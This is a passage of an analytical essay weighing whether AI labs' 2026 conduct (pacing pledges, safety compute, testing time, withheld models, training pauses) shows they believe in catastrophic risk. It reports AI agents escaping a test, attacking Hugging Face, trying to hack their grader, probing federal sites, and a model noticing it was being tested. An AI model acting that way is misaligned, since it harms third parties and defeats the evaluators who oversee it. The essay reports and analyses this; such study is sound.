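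Some builders may believe the danger is real and accept it for the sake of another goal. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, who organised the 2023 statement, accuses utilitarians at AI companies of this. Utilitarians want to maximise total wellbeing, regardless of whose it is. If AI systems can feel more pleasure than humans while using fewer resources, a strict utilitarian might risk human extinction to fill the universe with happy machines. In the entry calculation, L is small for this builder even if q₁ is large.

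Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who guesses that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. He guesses that another 5% or so accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks's evidence about particular leaders consists largely of friendships, marriages and links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He concedes that perhaps none of these leaders would endorse extinction.

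A builder with more ordinary values could also accept some risk. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, a 0.4-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction would cause about the same number of deaths on average. Someone who thought a year's delay would lower the risk by less than 0.4 points could favour speed on humanitarian grounds, even if they put the total risk at 20%.

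### The reply that these defences justify anything

Critics object that the first two defences would excuse almost any conduct. A lab can always find a rival that it considers worse, and even if every American competitor were careful, it could still point to China. The labs can't all be more careful than each other, so some of them must be wrong. The argument about influence never gives a lab a reason to slow down, because a lab that moves faster has more influence. Curi and colleagues reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objects more bluntly to building such a product at all.

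The AI researcher David Krueger makes a more specific objection in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, recorded by openparliament.ca. He says the companies' motives include money, the belief that somebody else will build AI, and, for some people, a wish to see AI replace humanity. But he thinks they are wrong to assume that nobody can stop the race. Training frontier models takes enormous quantities of chips and energy, so governments could slow everyone down by controlling access to them. If Krueger is right, the 20% that each lab treats as fixed is partly a result of all the labs making that assumption.

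The critics are right that "someone worse would do it" is a poor justification when a lab never says what would make it stop. It is still a plausible explanation of the lab's behaviour, and observers can check it. A lab that builds AI only because its rivals do should want them to slow down and be willing to slow down with them.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026 the leaders of several labs said they wanted exactly that. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a controlled test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation organisation METR published an investigation of the incident in August. Amodei said the agents behaved like a fanatical collective, attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. He warned that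 a more capable group with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, and said it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's failure.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that no lab had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Three days earlier OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted as a generational leap.

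In his essay of 12 September, Amodei said he wanted to slow down because of the Hugging Face incident and because AI had recently been speeding up AI research. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would embed outside safety evaluators and give them continuing access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He stressed that "pacing" did not mean halting training.

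Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that on 13 September he added that slowing down would have a downside but would be worth it. Musk's whole response was "Dario is right". President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy" on 14 September. Three days later, Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, complained that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended the position they had endorsed.

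On 30 November Altman went further, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people," he wrote. He said he would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

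As evidence of belief, these announcements differ mainly in whether they depend on what others do. An actor making a conditional pledge promises to act only if rivals or governments act too, whereas one taking a unilateral step accepts a disadvantage whatever its rivals do.

| Date in 2026 | Announcement | Does it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|
| July and September | OpenAI pauses training after incidents | No |
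| 12 September | Anthropic promises access to embedded evaluators | No |
| 12 September | Amodei proposes limits on pace, first among democracies and then worldwide | Yes |
| 12 September | Altman promises evaluators similar access | No, but Anthropic had gone first |
| 12 September | Musk says Amodei is right | He promised nothing |
| 30 November | Altman calls for limits on superintelligence | Largely, since he wants every lab to commit |
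| 30 November | Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model | No |

A conditional pledge costs an insincere lab very little if the condition is unlikely to be met. Suppose slowing down would cost a lab $20 billion, and the lab sees a 5% chance that its rivals and the government will agree. The pledge then has an expected cost of $1 billion, and the good publicity might be worth that much. If the chance of agreement rose to 50%, the expected cost would be $10 billion, and the same pledge would be much better evidence that the lab was sincere. Bessent had ruled out a pause four days before Amodei's essay appeared, so the industry had little reason to expect anyone to take up its offer soon. Amodei also presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". Those terms would appeal to a lab that was worried about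 catastrophe, but an unworried lab would also lose little by offering them.

The conditions don't prove bad faith, because a lab that fully believed the warnings might still be unwilling to stop alone, as each of the five labs was in the earlier example.

OpenAI's pauses are harder to dismiss because they held back the company's own work. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the September pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. But a company with no fear of extinction might well pause after such an incident, if only to avoid lawsuits. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI takes misbehaving agents seriously, but weaker evidence of what it expects from superintelligence.

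### Musk's pause letter and xAI

Musk had supported a slowdown before. Grech notes that he signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt. Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared. He announced the company that July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

Someone who wanted everyone to stop, expected others to refuse and thought he would be more careful than Google or OpenAI might sign the pause letter and start an AI company in the same month. Musk's doing both could therefore reflect either reluctant racing or hypocrisy. When he introduced xAI, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could but didn't think a pause was realistic.

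An opportunist would have had even more reason to sign. In March 2023 xAI had no model, so the letter's proposed ban on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, would have held back OpenAI while barely affecting Musk. His signature is therefore very poor evidence that he feared a catastrophe. His warnings from 2014, when he had no AI company to promote, are better evidence.

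xAI's later conduct is better evidence of whether Musk founded it to be more careful than the existing labs. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report at the time, which drew criticism from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. If Musk had started xAI because he thought the existing labs were too reckless, it should at least have matched their precautions. The release makes it less likely that he saw xAI mainly as a way to reduce the risk, though he may still think the risk is high.

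### Telling a reluctant racer from an indifferent one

A reluctant racer would prefer everyone to slow down, while an indifferent racer is content with the race. They behave most alike when competition is close, so the most useful observations come when it eases. If a lab races only because a worse rival might win, a comfortable lead removes much of its reason to hurry, and it should use some of that lead to work on safety. An indifferent lab would use the lead to win customers. Similarly, if a rival pauses, a reluctant lab can slow down a little too, while an indifferent one has an opportunity to overtake.

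Whether a lab shares its safety discoveries is also evidence of how much risk it sees. A lab that fears a catastrophe benefits when its competitors become safer, because their accidents could kill its own people. So it has reason to share a method for detecting deceptive models, even if keeping the method to itself would help it sell to cautious banks. A lab indifferent to catastrophe would share only discoveries with no commercial value.

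A reluctant racer should also work to bring about the agreement it says it is waiting for. It could pay for technology to verify a slowdown, let inspectors test it in its own data centres, and publish the exact terms on which it would stop, including which rivals would have to join and what evidence it would accept. Publishing terms is easy at first, but it makes later excuses harder. If a lab added a condition each time its rivals made a concession, it would look increasingly as if it had never wanted to stop.

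Outsiders can learn something even without an agreement. The argument about a worse rival gives a lab a reason to keep up, but much less reason to pull far ahead or to start races in new areas where no rival threatens it. If a lab that says it is racing reluctantly is repeatedly the first to hand its research over to AI, its rivals' conduct can't fully explain what it does.

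## What spending, compute and staff for safety imply

A lab that would rather not race should at least put serious resources into safety while it does. Outsiders try to estimate this from computing power, numbers of researchers, publications and grants. All four measures are rough, partly because labs decide what to call safety.

### What outsiders can count

The newest figure for a single lab comes from Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that labs report how they divide their computing power, or compute. Safety took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI systems took about 12%.

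Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the 6% depends on best-effort labels for a single week. Figures that Gan takes from Anthropic's prospectus allow a rough estimate in dollars. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of the year, which leaves about $4.1 billion a quarter for everything else. Six per cent of that is about $240 million a quarter, or $1 billion a year. The true figure is probably lower, because "everything else" includes free users as well as research.

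Whether 6% of compute is a lot depends on what safety researchers need. Someone who spends a month reading a model's transcripts uses very little compute. Spending on compute for safety can also grow a lot while its share stays the same. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill quadrupled in a year, so if safety's share stayed the same, spending on compute for safety quadrupled too.

The newest figure for OpenAI is the company's own estimate, reported in August, that safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026). That is a real expense, but the compute is used to monitor models at work, not to research how to make the next ones safer. A company whose agents had just attacked another company's platform might want this monitoring even if it had no fear of human extinction.

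*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that, across the whole field, the equivalent of 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. Even after that growth, the field was smaller than the group of AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The 2025 total is probably too low, because a reader thought the analysis left out dozens of organisations and the author agreed to add some.

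Publications are easy to count, but it is hard to infer from them how much effort labs put into safety. *How much of AI labs research is safety* collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, then had a language model judge from each title whether the work concerned safety. A title gives little indication of how many people or chips a project used. Labs also have commercial reasons to publish their safety work and keep their best capability research secret, so safety's share of publications probably overstates its share of research effort.

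Grants are often public, but they don't include what labs spend on their own staff. In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million for outside research on controlling superhuman systems. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest private funder, planned to give about $40 million for technical safety research.

Work that serves both safety and capability is hard to classify in any of these counts. Researchers worried about alignment did much of the early work on training models from human feedback, and the method then made ChatGPT pleasant enough to use that OpenAI could sell it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the company's plan to automate AI research by March 2028 could serve safety too, because an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". If OpenAI counted a tenth of that project as safety, its safety budget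 might rise enormously even if nobody's work changed.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The promise was less precise than it sounded, because it tied the amount to what OpenAI had in July 2023 and the company kept acquiring chips. If its stock of chips doubled every year (an invented rate), the promise could mean very different things.

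| Possible reading | Share of OpenAI's compute over four years |
|---|---|
| A fifth of all its compute, including chips it acquired later | 20% |
| A fifth of its 2023 chips in each of the four years | about 5% |
| A fifth of one year's use of its 2023 chips, spread over four years | about 1% |

The words "secured to date" make the first reading less likely, though a casual reader would have understood the pledge that way. Under either of the other readings, OpenAI could have kept its word with much less compute.

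Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it and moved the remaining members into other research groups. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that month that its compute never came close to 20%. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never made clear how they would calculate the 20%.

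If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI's refusals to give its safety researchers chips are better evidence of what its leaders believed than its promise to do so. The promise was public, and OpenAI stood to gain from it, for instance by attracting applications from researchers who cared about the problem. It refused the requests in private, when there weren't enough chips for everyone. Leaders who seriously feared superintelligence would have been less likely to keep refusing, though they might have thought the danger was years away or that these particular experiments weren't worth the chips. Fortune's sources may also have had grievances.

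The episode shows why a promise to spend is a weak signal when nobody outside can check it. Suppose a lab that believes in the danger would make such a promise with probability 0.4, and a lab that doubts it with probability 0.3. An observer who starts at 30% should then move to only 36%. Now suppose that outside auditors will publish the lab's safety compute every quarter, using a definition agreed in advance. Some believers would hesitate, so their probability might fall to 0.35, but a doubter's might fall to 0.05. The same promise would then move the observer to 75%. (All these numbers are invented.)

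### Models of how much to spend

To judge whether $1 billion is a lot, an observer needs some idea of what a worried actor ought to spend. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) treats this as an ordinary economics problem. In the model, a country chooses how much income to give up each year for ten years to lower a one-time risk that AI kills everyone at the end of that period.

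The baseline uses American figures and assumes that the risk is 1% without any spending, and that even unlimited spending could remove only half of it. Spending one year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that removable part. A life is valued at $10 million, roughly what American agencies assume when they write safety rules, and future generations are given no weight. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

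The answer is so large because a life is valued at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of losing it is therefore worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0 to 2% along with the other uncertain assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, either because the risk was tiny or because spending did too little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put the right amount at 1% of American GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, also find that standard cost-benefit analysis calls for much more spending on catastrophic risks, without relying on the interests of future generations.

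In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider several possible outcomes of AI. In the best one, an AI that shares human goals runs a fully automated economy for everyone's benefit. In others, a misaligned AI takes over and people die out, either at once or later, perhaps after the AI gains a new ability. They then model how much risk an imaginary planner who cares about everyone's welfare would accept in return for faster growth, and how much the planner would spend to reduce that risk.

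In Growiec and Prettner's model, the planner spends a great deal on safety even when the risk is low, and may prefer not to build the AI at all if the risk can't be eliminated. The second result holds only if there is a limit to how good life can get. If extra wealth kept improving life without limit, a big enough boom could outweigh the chance of extinction, though the planner would still spend heavily on safety. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little. But their planner has no rivals, so the gap between its budget and actual spending doesn't measure how much labs and governments doubt the risk.

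Gan asks where extra safety compute should come from. At the start, a lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. With that split, AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A regulator then tries to lower the risk without customers losing more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over those 18 months.

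If customers give up the compute, safety's share can rise to 14.8%, and the risk falls to 58%. Putting more than a third of compute into safety at the start and less later lowers the risk to 51%, because early discoveries protect against everything that follows. Taking compute from customers sacrifices less than slowing research if customers could use most of the chips that research will free once it finishes. Slowing research sacrifices less if they couldn't, or if capability research takes more than about 64% of compute. Gan thinks Anthropic is probably above 64%, since at least 73% of its compute spending in early 2026 went on something other than paying customers.

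Gan's model is a poor tool for inferring beliefs. With fixed shares, the safety share depends on how much service the regulator is willing to take from customers, so a regulator who put the risk at 25% would choose the same share as one who put it at 75%.

### Working back from spending to belief

Jones's model is more useful here because it can run in reverse. Let p be the risk if nobody spends anything. The first dollar is worth spending when

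6.93 × 0.5 × 122 × p > 1

The 6.93 measures how quickly spending starts to reduce the removable risk. It is ten years multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, since a year's GDP halves that risk. The 0.5 is the share of the risk that money can remove. The 122 is what people's remaining lives are worth in years of GDP, after allowing for the ten-year wait. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 423, so the first dollar is worthwhile only if p is above 1/423, or about 0.24%. (Jones's own shortcut rounds the first number down to 5, which gives 0.33%.)

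For a country that spends a share g of its GDP, the matching risk is

p = e^(6.93g) / (423 × (1 − g)²)

The numerator grows because each extra dollar removes less risk than the last, and the denominator shrinks because people mind each extra sacrifice more when they have less left to consume.

| Spending per year | Share of American GDP | Risk at which it would be optimal |
|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion | 0.01% | 0.24% |
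| $310 billion | 1% | 0.26% |
| $1.6 trillion | 5% | 0.37% |
| $2.6 trillion | 8.3% | 0.5% |
| $4.9 trillion | 15.8% | 1% |

Nobody has a reliable total for US spending on AI safety. The first row assumes $3.1 billion, about three times the rough estimate for Anthropic's safety compute. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) argued in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post based on Jones's paper, that spending should be more than a thousand times higher. Starting from the first row's $3.1 billion, spending would have to rise a hundredfold to reach 1% of GDP.

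That hundredfold increase would raise the implied belief only from 0.24% to 0.26%. In this model the early dollars are all about equally useful, so a country should spend either nothing or an enormous amount. A small budget, whether $1 billion or $10 billion, therefore shows only that a country following the model would put the risk at about 0.25% or less.

America probably isn't behaving like the single, well-informed person in the model. If it were, the result would mean that America is less worried than the sceptics. Optimal spending in the model would be nearly 6% of GDP if the median superforecaster's 0.4% risk of extinction by 2100 all fell in the next ten years.

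### When others bear most of the loss

An actor that puts the risk at p but bears only a share s of the loss spends as if the risk were p × s. To infer its belief, we therefore have to divide the risk implied by its spending by s. Suppose a government puts the risk at 10% but would suffer only 2% of the loss that Jones counts. It would spend as if it bore the whole loss and the risk were 0.2%, so it would spend nothing.

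The next table gives the risk above which the first dollar spent on safety is worthwhile. The rows vary the share of the removable risk that spending a year of American GDP would eliminate. The other assumptions are Jones's.

| What a year's GDP would remove | Actor bears the whole loss | Actor bears 20% | Actor bears 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 20% | 0.73% | 3.7% | 37% |
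| 5% | 3.2% | 16% | Not even at 100% |

Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, so it would fall roughly in the 20% column if it valued its citizens' lives equally and ignored everyone else's. The United States is in the first column only because Jones's model leaves out foreigners. It is also a free-rider compared with a planner who cared about the whole world.

A company would lose far less in a catastrophe than a country would. In the model, America stands to lose 122 years of GDP, or about $3.8 quadrillion. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation in November was about 0.04% of that. Under the model's assumptions, a lab that cared only about its shareholders wouldn't spend anything on safety, even if it were certain of disaster. Anthropic does spend money on safety, so this calculation must leave something out. Its leaders may care about people who don't own shares,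 or safety may help sell the product. The first few safety projects may also do much more good than the model assumes, since in the model the first billion dollars is hardly more useful than the hundredth billion.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives further reasons why AI companies spend too little on safety. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so bankruptcy limits its losses however much harm it does. Safety research also has large upfront costs, and rivals can use the results. In both cases the company counts only part of the harm or benefit, so it may spend too little even if it takes the danger seriously. But the article also lists overconfidence among founders. Founders who are too optimistic spend little because they sincerely think the risk is low, so it would be correct to infer that belief from their spending.

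A lab that spends little on safety might put the risk at 0.1% or at 30%, so critics are wrong to treat a small safety budget as proof of insincerity.

### Is money what safety research lacks?

Some worried people might spend little because they don't know what to buy. Safety research may be short of good ideas and of people able to carry them out, in which case another billion dollars would mostly raise salaries. Someone who thinks this way (the bottom row of the table) would spend nothing until the risk passed 3.2%, even if they bore the whole loss. That threshold would rise to 16% if they thought spending a year's GDP would remove only 1% of the removable risk.

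Gan's calculations also show how a lab could be terrified of catastrophe and still see little point in giving safety more compute. When safety research is a quarter as productive as in the main case, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 97.9%, and nearly tripling safety's share of compute lowers it only to 96.8%.

The objection doesn't fit OpenAI's superalignment team well, because by Leike's account the team had experiments to run and not enough chips. Some safety work, such as monitoring, security and slow, repetitive testing, mostly needs money and staff rather than clever ideas. If OpenAI is right that AI will soon do safety research itself, labs will also be able to use chips in place of scarce researchers, and the objection will get weaker.

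A lab that fears a catastrophe but is short of good safety projects could still train new researchers, save money for later or slow down. In Gan's model, if nine-tenths of what people learn about safety comes without dedicated compute, for example from studying models already in use, slowing capability research is always a cheaper way to reduce the risk than taking more compute from customers. Slowing down can backfire only if people learn little or nothing in the extra time, because the world then spends longer with dangerous systems and is no better at controlling them. A lab that says spending more wouldn't improve safety should therefore also say whether slowing down would help.

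## Testing time, withheld models and delayed training

Slowing down is harder to fake than a safety budget, which a lab can inflate by relabeling ordinary research as safety research. A lab that slows down may go a month with nothing new to sell, and it can't buy that time back. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes frontier AI as an "existential race" for market share, in which a company that falls behind may lose much more than a few weeks' sales.

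Outsiders can see part of what a lab gives up by delaying a model. The date a model goes on sale is public, and rivals' releases show how far a late model has fallen behind. But usually only the lab knows when the model was ready, when testing began and what release date it had planned, so a lab's claim that it delayed a model is hard to check.

### From months of testing to days

Labs do much of their testing for dangerous abilities near the end of training, when the model is almost ready to sell. Testers had about six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks from GPT-4o, released that May, into a single week. OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date, and they invited staff to the launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person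 told the Post. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners.

The invitations are better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed than the number of days spent on testing. Leaders who plan a party before seeing the test results either expect good results or plan to keep the date even if the results are bad. Expecting good results was reasonable here, because GPT-4o was not much more capable than models OpenAI had been selling for months. Planning the party before seeing the results would be much more worrying with a model that was a large step forward.

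In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its newest models from months to days. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI said automated tests had made it more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

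System cards, the safety reports that labs publish with new models, now often run to hundreds of pages, but they describe what testers found in much more detail than how long the testing took. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 does give some dates. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, received an early version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, twelve days after Apollo first had access. In that time, Apollo ran tests and found that the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

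According to the card for Claude Mythos Preview, published that April, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before letting its own staff use an early version widely. It had never held such a review before. These are only two cards from one company, but they suggest that some important checks still take days.

### Why days are a poor measure of effort

Automation partly justifies shorter testing. Ten people who each check 100 of a model's answers a day would need 60 days to check 60,000, which another AI model could grade overnight. A week of testing in 2026 may therefore cover more than six months of testing did in 2022.

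Some tests can't go any faster. If an agent needs three days to finish a task, more chips won't shorten the test. People also need time to think of tricks that nobody has tried. Automation can also make testers dependent on the model they are testing. According to the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic's staff used the model itself to fix problems in its evaluation software under time pressure, which a badly misaligned model could have exploited.

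The dates on which testers found each serious problem would be a better guide to whether a lab tested for long enough than the length of the tests. If testers were still finding new problems at the same rate when testing ended, the lab stopped too early, however long it had tested. Without those dates, a short testing period is only weak evidence that a lab's leaders doubt the danger.

### Models that labs held back

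Withholding a finished model gives up sales more directly. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the full version for nine months, saying people might misuse it. The decision cost OpenAI little because it had no commercial product at the time. Some researchers suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity.

Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic therefore turned away most potential customers for its best model for about two months. A company that did not fear extinction might have done the same, because it would not want criminals to use its product to hack banks.

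In August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI concluded that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Outsiders don't know the original release date, so they can't tell how many of those days were added to the schedule.

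### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the summer and autumn

OpenAI also delayed the training of unfinished models. Labs first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text and other data. They later use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When it published that account on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided project by project what could restart. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's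 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It said that safety and alignment projects would move to its new, more secure systems first, which meant a longer delay for other research. A company interested only in reassuring the public would have little reason to choose that order, though outsiders mostly cannot check whether OpenAI followed it.

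The second pause began on 25 September, after the incidents on federal websites. By 23 October OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted four weeks at most. Condon reported that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

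Anthropic stopped some of its own work that summer but disclosed this only later. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had shut down its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after its July incidents. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the report. Product teams had also stopped developing new features, and about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. They could return only when their teams had met specified security criteria.

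Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said publicly that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By then it had probably already paused some of its own training. An unannounced pause earns a company no publicity, and this one fit poorly with what Anthropic was telling reporters, so it is good evidence that Anthropic's managers were worried, at least about agents breaking into other people's computers.

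### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated his call for the industry to slow down without stopping, and announced four measures that slowed Anthropic down. This next slowdown did not follow an accident. Constantin (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

| Measure | Terms | What Anthropic gives up |
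|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model starts later | It moves from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress | Part of its lead, and some early sales of the new model |
| A new frontier model can't immediately help improve its successors | Anthropic waits 14 days after training, and may lengthen the wait | Some research speed |
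| General releases of new frontier models wait | They resume when Anthropic has better classifiers, programs that screen for misuse | Sales of models that are otherwise ready |
| Technical staff move to alignment, security and safeguards | More than 100 people, on top of dozens in earlier months | The time of people who make its models more capable |

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the staff came from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) teams. They include several of the company's most senior leaders in capability research. Anthropic also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

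Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the legal minimum of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for everyone (Gangwar 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). During the wait, Anthropic can still do research with the previous model, so it loses only the extra help the new one would have given. A company that was racing reluctantly would behave like this, accepting a short delay alone and a longer one if its rivals had to wait too. The gap would also suit a company that wanted to look restrained while slowing down very little.

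It isn't clear that other labs followed. Constantin points out that the day before, Google DeepMind had attributed its Gemini model's latest leap to self-improvement.

### What six weeks might cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it did in 12 weeks in late 2025.

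The cost in money is harder to estimate. Anthropic's existing models stay on sale, so a six-week delay costs it only the extra revenue the new model would have earned in that time. Its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion is about $1.3 billion a week, or $7.8 billion over six weeks. The estimates below use guessed percentages and assume that sales stay at that level and that the new model reaches customers exactly six weeks late.

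| Effect of the new model on sales | Sales lost through the delay |
|---|---|
| Raises them by 10% | $0.8 billion |
| Raises them by 25% | $2.0 billion |
| Raises them by 50% | $3.9 billion |
| Raises them by 25%, but the delay also drives away 5% of existing business for a year | $5.4 billion |

These figures will double if Anthropic's sales have doubled by the time the model is ready, and shrink, perhaps to nothing, if its engineers make up the lost time later in training. Lost profit is also smaller than lost sales, since Anthropic avoids the expense of serving the missing customers and can find other uses for the chips it had set aside for pretraining. A reasonable central guess is $2 billion, or about 3% of a year's sales.

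This calculation assumes that the delay costs Anthropic that $2 billion and that a catastrophe would cost it its entire November valuation of $1.5 trillion. If the delay removes 5% of the risk of catastrophe, it is worth the cost to a company that puts that risk above 2.7%. If it removes only 1% of the risk, the threshold is about 13%. Amodei's estimate of 25% is above both thresholds, so the delay is at least consistent with his stated beliefs. A sceptic's estimate of 1% would be below both, so the sceptic would need some other reason to wait.

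### Other reasons to wait

Anthropic may have had other reasons for the measures. Amodei openly wanted people to notice them, and called them "a demonstration of our belief in these principles" in an essay where he asked Congress to regulate the whole industry. A company that doubted the danger might pay $2 billion for a law that suited it, or for a reputation that won over cautious customers. In September, Nolan (2026) had already observed in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety while both prepared to sell shares.

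The share offering explains the timing of the November announcement better than it explains the delay. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei published his essay 11 days later, after the company had raised its $81 billion. If he had wanted to attract buyers by looking careful, he would have announced the delay before the sale. If he had feared that the news would deter buyers, he would have had a reason to wait, but withholding an important decision would have been legally risky. Perhaps Anthropic decided on the delay after the sale, or perhaps its lawyers thought a six-week delay was too trivial to mention.

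The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. The reports by ABC News and Constantin both appeared after trading had closed, so the rise may have had nothing to do with how investors viewed the delay.

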